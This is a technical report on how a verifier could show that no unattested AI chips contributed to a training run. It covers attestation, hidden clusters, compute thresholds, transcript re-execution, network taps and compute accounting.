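# Proving that no unattested chips contributed to an AI training run

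## What attestation proves and what it leaves open

Attestation lets a computer chip produce a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer puts the signing key in the hardware, so a distant party can check the statement without trusting the chip's owner. Developers make the most capable AI models in training runs, computations that occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Governments may want to limit these runs or attach conditions to them, and attestation could help check compliance. The prover is the developer or state that claims to have complied, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. An unattested chip is an AI chip that gives the verifier no signed statement, because it cannot produce one, its owner has turned the feature off, or the verifier does not know the chip exists.

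Suppose a developer has agreed to train a model with no more than a certain number of operations. The developer provides valid attestations from all 10,000 chips in one cluster (a group of chips linked so that they can share a job), along with a log of the run, and the total in the log is under the limit. Those attestations would look the same even if a second cluster of 10,000 chips, in a building the verifier doesn't know about, had done the first half of the training.

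### How a chip attests

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes the general pattern. A device produces evidence about itself, a program checks the evidence against a policy, and another party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. NVIDIA, the main maker of GPUs for AI training, has published only part of how its own attestation works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and intercepting their exchanges with an H100, a GPU from the first NVIDIA generation to support attestation.

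At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses on the chip, and a certificate for that key identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Further certificates link this one to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. This process, called secure boot, blocks firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The GPU also measures the code it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of these measurements, so this key depends on both the chip and the firmware.

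The verifier's software first collects the certificates. It traces them to its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver might supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service that they are all still valid. If the certificates pass, the software requests a report and includes a fresh random number so that the prover cannot replay an old report. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifiers for the driver and firmware versions, and the GPU signs it with the attestation key. If the signature is valid, the software fetches the expected values, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements, and fails the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

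This evidence identifies a platform but not the training job running on it, because the report covers firmware, configuration and driver but not the developer's own code. Confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a computation in protected memory that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter, narrows that gap. In the setup that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes, a remote party checks a signed measurement of the isolated software on the main processor together with the GPU's own report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs across several of them. That claim is out of date as stated, because the benchmarking paper describes encrypted links between GPUs in a multi-GPU system. The underlying concern about scale still has some merit,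 since a frontier run spans far more accelerators than one such system holds.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose going further with workload certificates, which are signed records confirming that a given model came from given code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. They think that with a secure boot the owner cannot switch off, the chip's system software might also prevent the owner from deleting a certificate or failing to make one, but nobody has built this yet.

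How far the hardware can be trusted is a separate dispute. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls it unlikely that the confidentiality would hold against all state-level capabilities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that such hardware is not designed to be secure against an attacker with physical access, which a prover has to its own chips. A report might therefore be false, but even with flawless hardware, the verifier in the example would know no more about the second cluster.

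### Why valid reports do not make a complete set

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what an attestation result contains, including the driver version, the firmware version, whether the measurements match and whether the random number matches. Each entry describes the GPU that sent the report. A verifier could collect 10,000 reports showing that a chip is genuine and runs particular software, but no number of such reports proves that there are no other chips.

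The same point holds for probabilities. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. A prover with a single cluster would produce 10,000 valid reports. A prover with a hidden second cluster would produce the same 10,000, because its declared chips really do run the declared software. A verifier who began with a 10 percent suspicion of a second cluster should therefore still have a 10 percent suspicion after reading every report. (A second cluster that exchanged data with the first is a different matter, since attested software could log the exchange.)

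A total from some other source, such as the number of chips the prover has acquired, could shift the suspicion. An early proposal for monitoring training, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), already included this element. It suggested that firmware on each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory, and that inspectors should examine the logs of a random sample of chips. Because inspectors can only sample chips they know about, the proposal also required chip-producing countries to track chips through the supply chain, to prevent an owner from secretly buying more and understating the total.

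A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Attestation helps verify correctness. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq in 1991. In 1995, according to a US Department of Energy timeline, its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should verify both correctness and completeness. The IAEA's assurance that a declaration is complete comes from its ability to detect undeclared material and activities, rather than from a closer reading of the declaration.

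### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues took the IAEA's distinction as the starting point for a framework about AI. Their goal is to verify that all large-scale AI development and deployment, by which they mean the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, keeps to agreed rules. They break this into four subgoals:

- **1.A:** Declared uses of chips are accurate. The developer really did train the model as declared.
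- **1.B:** Declared uses comply with the rule. An honest declaration can still describe a run that was over the limit.
- **2.A:** Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** There are no large undeclared clusters, whether inside a known data center, in a building of their own, or spread over many small sites.

If all four hold, every large use of chips is accurately declared and permitted, so compliance follows. Some rules can be verified with only some of the four. For example, 2.B is enough to verify a cap on how many chips an actor may own, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips do.

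The claim that no unattested chips contributed to a training run falls under 2.A and 2.B. Unrecorded work on the model by chips in a known cluster is a failure of 2.A, and the second cluster in the example is a failure of 2.B. Workload certificates, if they worked as intended, would resolve 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but leave 2.B open. Baker and colleagues describe an on-chip remedy for 2.B, a tamper-proof chip with a lock that blocks forbidden workloads wherever the chip is. But this remedy gives assurance only after someone has found the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters too.

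Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, so very good answers elsewhere cannot make up for a weak answer on 2.B. A prover who wants to hide a violation has to get past only one of the four checks, and will pick the one least likely to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that the four subgoals have detection probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 20 percent, with 2.B last. The regime would catch this prover about 20 percent of the time, even though the average is 75 percent, and raising 1.A from 95 to 99 percent would not change that.

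Baker and colleagues attach two qualifications. The least-watched route may be so costly that the prover takes a riskier one. A prover may also split a violation between declared data centers and a small hidden cluster, keeping each share of the computation too small for its own check to detect. Splitting matters more for unattested chips because subgoals 2.A and 2.B concern the same quantity, so computation missed under one adds to computation missed under the other. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the amount that matters overall.

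### Measuring what could be missing

A verifier can rarely rule out every unattested chip, so the practical question is how much computation such chips could have supplied. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak rate of each chip, the running time, and the utilization, which is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the training compute of frontier models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade.

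In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues credit an H100 with 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 100 percent utilization, a ceiling that real training runs do not reach. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days; at 50 percent utilization they would perform half as many. The verifier cannot observe the utilization of a hidden cluster, so it is prudent to assume a high value. For a declared cluster, the risk is that the prover understates what the chips can achieve, which leaves room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a declared workload that runs unnecessarily slowly as a warning sign.

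Chips differ in speed, so counting them can mislead. H100-equivalents (H100e) express a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same total peak computing rate. Two chips that each have half an H100's peak rate make 1 H100e, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, using the figure above. A chip's peak rate depends on the number format it calculates in, so the comparison has to use the same format for both chips.

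The installed base is the stock of all working AI chips, whoever holds them, and new shipments add to it. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, after 0.5 million in 2023. If that estimate was right, 2 to 2.5 million H100s had shipped by the end of 2024. The hidden cluster of 10,000 would be 0.4 to 0.5 percent of them, so a count that is off by one percent would miss it.

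### Chips that send no report

Smuggled chips are the most familiar kind of unattested chip. They left the factory as ordinary products and then went to a buyer or place that the seller's records do not show. Many may have working attestation, but it is of little use if the verifier cannot request a report.

Legacy GPUs lack usable attestation altogether. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of specialized AI chips had already been sold, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. In his analysis, these chips and less efficient training on ordinary hardware limit how small a training run a verifier can reliably detect. He expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster.

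A state may also make AI chips at home, outside the verifier's sight. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration makes most of the supply comparatively easy to watch, but it doesn't help the verifier track the rest. Domestic chips may support confidential computing too, since Baker and colleagues list China's Huawei among the designers that have built or announced some form of it. But a chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer at the root of the certificate chain, and a rival government may not trust that manufacturer.

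Finally, some modern GPUs could attest but do not. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU resets, so an owner can leave it off. Baker and colleagues count switching off an optional secure boot as tampering if a verification scheme depends on it. They propose detecting this through compute accounting, which checks whether the declared uses of chips add up to all the computation those chips could have done, or through offline licensing, under which a chip needs periodic authorization to keep working normally. Rented GPUs may attest, but not to the verifier of the training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers may rent data-center capacity in another jurisdiction, and a GPU there may send valid reports only to its owner or the local regulator.

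## Deciding what has to be proved and how much hidden compute matters

Before searching for chips that send no report, a verifier has to settle what exactly the prover is claiming. People often run together three claims of very different scope:

- The run claim: no outside chip contributed to this training run.
- The company claim: this company did no other large training.
- The country claim: nobody in this country did any large training beyond what it declared.

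Proving one claim does not prove another. A developer can show that its run was clean while it trains a second model elsewhere. The run claim can also be false when the company claim is true, because a company that did no other training may have started its run from weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that another company supplied.

### What each claim needs

The run claim concerns one model, one list of chips, and a start and end date. Outside computation can help the run only if its results enter the run as starting weights, updates during training, or data. The verifier therefore needs attested records of what the listed chips ran and of every input to the run, but does not need to know what other chips the company has.

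Those records do little to prove the company claim. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed records of their large training runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. To prove that, the verifier needs a complete list of the chips the company owned or rented and an account of what each one did. Even the totals are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That interval is more than 900,000 H100e wide, several times what the largest publicly estimated training run would need. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their hardware, so part of the evidence has to come from cloud providers.

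The company claim also needs a definition of "large training". Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Published figures usually leave those experiments out. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* counts only the final run as training compute. A company could therefore honestly report one final run and omit experiments that together used more compute.

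For a rule that covers only development, Baker and colleagues think it can be enough to establish how much compute went to development and how much to other purposes, without checking everything the company does. For example, cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads, or some chips could come in fixed sets that are impractical for large training. The verifier then subtracts the compute accounted for in these ways from the total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the final step as an argument that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, and warn that this is hard to show with most methods of classifying workloads.

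The country claim covers every company, university and government agency, as well as undeclared buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) distinguishes unauthorized training runs from unauthorized data centers, which call for partly different methods. Audits of a developer's training records can reveal a forbidden run, while satellite images and customs data can point to a forbidden facility. The country claim requires both kinds of evidence. Checking only the famous laboratories would leave most chips unexamined, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

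Owners can also pool their chips. Shavit worries that a government might make several firms each contribute a small share to one forbidden run, so that an audit of any single firm would find little. He proposes treating all the owners as one large prover, which means inspecting many more chips. He calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. The number was 771 for an owner of 100,000 H100s and about 77,000 for a combined stock of 10 million. Both figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from, and the country claim puts that assumption in doubt.

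### From "no chip" to "no more than X"

Taken literally, each of these claims is false if even one chip was overlooked. Suppose a prover has 100,000 known chips, and an inspector can always recognize one that did forbidden work. If only one did, the inspector must examine 90,000 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. If about 2,900 did, a random sample of 78 gives the same chance of finding at least one.

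Baker and colleagues note that verification often relies on sampling and approximation, which may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Older GPUs and consumer hardware also provide computing power that nobody monitors. A verifier who required proof that no unattested chip contributed would therefore never be able to confirm compliance.

The workable claim is that hidden compute was no more than a stated amount over a stated period, with a stated level of confidence. For a company, the claim might read: "With 90 percent confidence, this company did less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of undeclared training this year."

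For the run claim, X follows from the rule and the attested log. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the log shows 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, outside chips would have to supply another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to reach the limit, so the verifier only has to rule out a contribution of that size. If the log shows 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the margin is only 10<sup>24</sup>, and the verifier has to rule out a contribution one-fortieth as large, which is harder. A developer can therefore make its run easier to verify by staying well below the limit.

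### How many chips a run needs

Rearranging the definition of training compute gives the number of chips that a run of a given size requires:

chips = training compute / (peak rate × utilization × seconds)

An H100's peak rate is 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, for dense arithmetic (with no operations skipped) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 contributes about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Contributing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time would therefore take about 2,900 chips.

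The table shows how the count changes with the assumptions. The middle two columns keep utilization at 40 percent.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days, 16-bit, 40% utilization | Either 200 days or 8-bit | Both 200 days and 8-bit | One year, 16-bit, 100% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 1,500 | 730 | 320 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 15,000 | 7,300 | 3,200 |
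| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 146,000 | 73,000 | 37,000 | 16,000 |

A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A longer run makes the developer wait for its model while rivals gain access to better hardware and methods. A prover with a small hidden cluster may accept that delay, so the verifier cannot assume that a secret run will last no longer than a typical public one.

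Lower-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. An H100's peak rate is about twice as high in 8-bit formats as in BF16, which halves the count if the whole run can use 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. The reduction is usually smaller because some steps of training need higher precision. The earlier ceiling for 10,000 hidden H100s assumed roughly this 8-bit rate. At the BF16 rate and 40 percent utilization, they would perform 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

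The chip count also depends on utilization. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly reach around 50 percent, which would lower the first entry in the table from 2,900 chips to about 2,300. Shavit assumed 100 percent utilization and a run of up to a year to find the smallest number of chips a violator could use. These assumptions, applied in the last column, cut the count by a factor of nine. The first column is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary developer would use, but a verifier that has to rule out a hidden run should plan for fewer chips.

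### Where the three sizes come from

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. This threshold was close to the frontier when legislators adopted the Act in 2024. Wasil and colleagues put that year's most powerful systems at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The threshold is now far below the frontier. Common estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month (Lee 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

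The next size, 10<sup>26</sup>, was the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed this threshold. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, also by xAI, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The true maximum may be higher, because these estimates cover only models we know enough about. For some closed models, Epoch AI has had to infer training compute from benchmark scores. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, or for the other closed frontier models released in 2026. OpenAI said Astra was its largest run yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC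 Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell hardware, a newer NVIDIA generation than the H100.

Estimating a run's compute requires its length as well as its chip count. Each of these GPUs can perform roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 30 days and 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 100 days. The estimate for Grok 4 lies between these two figures. A verifier who wants to set X as a share of the largest existing run should therefore check for newer estimates first.

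Any fixed X will also become outdated. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fall from 1/50 of the largest run's compute to 1/250 within a year. Raising X to keep pace keeps the verifier's task manageable, but the compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, so a higher X may let through models that once counted as dangerous. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can indefinitely prevent training with a specific amount of compute. They see its role as overseeing activity near the frontier, so that societies have time to prepare for new capabilities before they spread.

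### Setting lower thresholds for each check

Suppose the parties set X at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and use it as the threshold for both declared clusters (2.A) and undeclared ones (2.B). A prover could then secretly do 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training in each without crossing either threshold, for a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

With the buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest, each threshold would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a prover who stays below both could not exceed X. More generally, the thresholds for all the separate places where someone could hide compute must add up to no more than X, but they need not be equal. If meters in declared data centers can detect small discrepancies but the search for hidden sites is crude, the verifier might allow 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for declared data centers and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for hidden sites.

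Dividing the allowance further leaves less for each check. If the verifier checks separately for hidden clusters inside known data centers and at separate sites, halving 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> again leaves 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for each, or about 7,300 H100s under the table's first set of assumptions. The country claim also needs an allowance shared across owners, because ten companies that each hide slightly less than X could together hide almost ten times X.

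A small percentage of a large fleet can also exceed these thresholds. One percent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e. Over 100 days at 40 percent utilization, this compute could supply about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the whole allowance for declared clusters in the equal split. An accounting method accurate to one percent would therefore not be good enough for that company.

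Shavit's scheme needs a further margin for a different reason. A saved fingerprint of the model counts as evidence against the prover only if the chip recorded it after the run had passed the limit. A run that stops just past the limit would leave almost no such fingerprints, so he guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. To catch runs at the limit, the verifier has to set the scheme's threshold at half the limit, which by his calculations roughly doubles the number of chips to sample.

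Even with a buffer, splitting a violation changes the odds of detection. Suppose each of two checks has a 90 percent chance of catching the full violation but only a 40 percent chance of catching half of it. If the checks fail independently, a prover who splits the work evenly between them faces a 64 percent chance of being caught by at least one. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because both rely on the same informant, that chance could be as low as 40 percent. A verifier therefore has to test each check against the smaller violations and find out whether the checks share a weakness.

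## Showing that no outside chips fed an attested run

The run claim is the narrowest of the three claims, that this model came from these chips alone. Even if the developer hands over attested logs from every listed chip, outside chips could have contributed to the run in four ways.

| Outside contribution | How it reaches the run | What a good record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A file loaded before the first step | Excludes them if the weights are verifiably random; otherwise the earlier model needs its own record |
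| Updates during the run | Network traffic or a storage device | Excludes large ones if the record covers every link and the steps are reproducible |
| Synthetic data, or answers from a teacher model | Ordinary training data | Identifies the data, but not the chips that produced it |
| Earlier experiments | Settings in a configuration file | Cannot exclude them |

The run claim cannot cover the last row. Before a large run, developers try out learning rates, data mixtures and architectures on many smaller models. The useful results may fit into a few kilobytes, and a researcher could memorize the most important ones. The run claim should therefore explicitly exclude experiments. A verifier who cares about them needs the company claim.

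### Fixing the starting point

The record has to begin before training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol in which the developer first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The developer cannot later change any of these without changing the hash. The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer has to carry out one full training step on them and prove that it did so correctly. The developer could not have prepared the answer because it did not know the selection in advance.

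A hash fixes the starting weights but does not show where they came from. Weights that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to produce have a hash that looks like the hash of random numbers. For a run from scratch, the verifier can require random starting weights, for example by having them generated from a seed that both parties helped choose. If the run starts from an existing model, that model needs its own record, and so does every model it was built on, back to a random start. If any ancestor lacks a record, the verifier can conclude only that no outside chips have contributed since that ancestor.

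### Re-running parts of the transcript

During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points. The checkpoints, data, code and settings together form a training transcript. In Shavit's scheme, chips save fingerprints of the weights, which connect the transcript to the hardware. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply a transcript whose training steps would have led to the fingerprinted weights.

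To test a transcript, the verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, loads the first, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the second. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. Scher and Thiergart think that re-running parts of a run in a data center both sides trust could verify practically every property of the run, including its architecture, settings and data.

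Sampling segments, like sampling chips, easily misses a single violation. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 300 of them, using 3 percent of the training compute. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it is 3 percent. That one segment could hide half a training run if the weights after it came from another cluster. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a prover joins pieces of different runs into one transcript. They recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in how much the weights change.

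Re-execution tests only whether a transcript is faithful, meaning that running it produces the claimed weights. A transcript also needs to be unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced it except by doing the declared training. A dishonest developer might take finished weights and construct a transcript that appears to lead to them, using synthetic data, a convenient data order or specially chosen starting weights. To address this, Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers be required to use random starting weights and a random data order. They also proposed testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it saw most recently, as a model in training normally does.

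Baker and colleagues call these defenses powerful because a random order defeats any spoof that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. But researchers have tested them in only a few experiments, and a new kind of spoof might get past them. A random order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

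The code needs checking too. A program might look like training but copy finished weights out of its "data" files, and re-execution would reproduce the copying perfectly. One countermeasure in Baker and colleagues is to insist that every update has the form of gradient descent, the standard method of training:

W<sub>i+1</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> + u(g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>i</sub>), where g<sub>i</sub> = ∇<sub>W</sub> L(f<sub>W<sub>i</sub></sub>(X<sub>i</sub>))

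Here W<sub>i</sub> are the weights at step i, X<sub>i</sub> is the batch of data, f is the model and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient g<sub>i</sub> describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. The verifier runs these functions separately and checks the gradient with its own code. It can also limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of Python, which is far too short to contain a large model's weights.

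Even a faithful and unique transcript does not identify the chips that did the work. Outside chips could have carried out the declared steps on the declared data, and re-execution would give the same result. This matters less for a cap on training compute, because the transcript counts those steps whichever chips performed them. But the run claim is about which chips did the work, so the verifier needs signed logs that connect steps to chips. Baker and colleagues consider a cluster where only some chips keep logs. They suggest that each logging chip require a certificate from the chips it exchanges data with, or that the main processor list every chip's identity in the signed record.

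### What exact records would cost

Re-execution works best when two honest runs of the same step match exactly. On GPUs they often don't, because parallel threads can add rounded numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. The verifier can either accept small differences, and risk missing some cheating, or require the developer to make the runs match exactly.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose exact agreement, which they report slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The overhead is much larger when developers split individual layers across GPUs, a common technique for large models, because the existing settings for exact agreement then reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The proposed fix is custom software that does not exist yet.

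The purpose of exact agreement is to make zero-knowledge proofs practical. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a developer could prove that it had followed the committed procedure while keeping its weights and architecture secret. Baker and colleagues earlier estimated the overhead of such proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 percent on the training side, because their system proves only small samples of the computation.

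Throughout the run, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, and devices on the network independently hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later selects a step and some random entries from one of its results. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and proves that the selected entries are correct and match the published hashes. If the auditor selects 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of all entries in the result is 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Each proof can also include a running total of FLOP, and the proof fails if the total exceeds a limit that the developer committed to in advance.

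That tiny probability applies only to a step the auditor selects. A frontier run has a very large number of steps, so a single false step may go undetected unless the auditor selects it or another check covers every step.

The system is also still a design. Its authors expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Many frontier runs involve at least one of these, so verifiers will probably have to rely on ordinary re-execution in the near future.

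### Recording what enters the cluster

A transcript contains the inputs that the developer chose to declare. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, gives the verifier a separate record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps that hash all traffic, in both directions, on every link between a data center and the outside world. A secure cluster later checks the hashes against the original data, which the verifier never sees directly.

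The taps have to run all the time because someone could send in a complete replacement set of weights quickly. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link, typical at the edge of a data center, could deliver that in just over a minute. Someone could also carry the weights in on a storage device, so the verifier also needs cameras and inspections.

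Taps at the edge reveal little about work inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that its taps hinder the removal of results but do not directly prevent covert workloads. Taps between servers or chips would cover more, but each would capture 100 gigabytes to a terabyte per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect internal taps to store random samples or process the data immediately. The traffic may also be encrypted, and how to tell from it whether a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

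Synthetic data raises a different difficulty. Even if the developer declares it openly, the parties have to decide whether the rule counts only the compute used to write the text or also the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens (pieces of words) for the new model to learn from. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, writing them took 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training the teacher might have taken 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more. Part of what the teacher learned can reach the new model through a few terabytes of text, but the log of the new run would include neither amount of compute.

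Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could trace data by pointing to its place in a public dataset, naming the third party that supplied it or, for synthetic data, providing the program that generated it. To check the run claim, the verifier also needs to know which chips ran that program and where the teacher model's weights came from. The simplest solution is to generate all synthetic data on the listed chips, with a teacher that has a complete record of its own.

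Somebody could also hide an outside contribution in public text by planting it in a dataset before the developer collects it. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only datasets old enough to make such a plan impractically slow, but the model would then lack recent data. Ordinary web pages also contain text from other companies' models, and nobody can trace all of it to particular chips. A realistic claim would therefore rule out large undeclared synthetic datasets, but not every sentence generated on an outside chip.

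### Matching traffic between sites

When several data centers train one model together, each receives legitimate updates from the others. To confirm that these updates came only from listed sites, the verifier has to check that every block of data entering one site as an update has the same hash as a block that left another listed site.

Comparing the volume and timing of transfers is not enough, since an unlisted site could send the same amount of data on the same schedule. Comparing hashes checks the content, but the hashes won't match if equipment along the way compresses or re-encrypts the data, so the parties have to agree on where to take them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across data centers as an open problem, particularly where different organizations manage the links.

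A match also proves only that a listed site sent the block. That site might have received the underlying work from elsewhere, so every site needs taps on all its outside links. If one link at any site lacks a tap, the verifier can no longer rule out outside updates to the run as a whole.

### Adding up the work inside declared clusters

The checks so far trace the run's inputs to their sources. Compute accounting uses sensors or meters to estimate the total work the machines did, then compares that total with the declared jobs. This can reveal chips in a known cluster that contributed to the run but are missing from its record, as well as listed chips that also did other work.

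Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first counts the hours during which chips were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization)

If 100,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, a declared job of 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs all of them. If the developer secretly achieved 42 percent, the job needed only about 95,000. An error of two percentage points in the verifier's estimate therefore leaves about 5 percent of the capacity, or 5,000 chips' worth of work, unexplained. At 40 percent utilization, that is 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year. The hidden work might take up 5 percent of every chip's time, so an inspector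 would not necessarily find 5,000 suspicious machines.

The verifier can close this gap by assuming a higher utilization, but that creates false alarms. If it assumes 50 percent and an honest developer manages only 40, a fifth of the cluster appears unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient. They still expect significant error bars, because achievable utilization depends on workload, hardware and software quality.

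The second method estimates the number of operations from the power that the chips draw. The relationship between power and operations depends on temperature, clock speed, number format and how much data the chips move. GPUs also repeat some operations during training because that can be more efficient than storing the results. If the sensors indicate 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the transcript accounts for 10<sup>26</sup>, the difference could be legitimate repetition or a hidden job. Banning repetition would remove this ambiguity but make training substantially less efficient.

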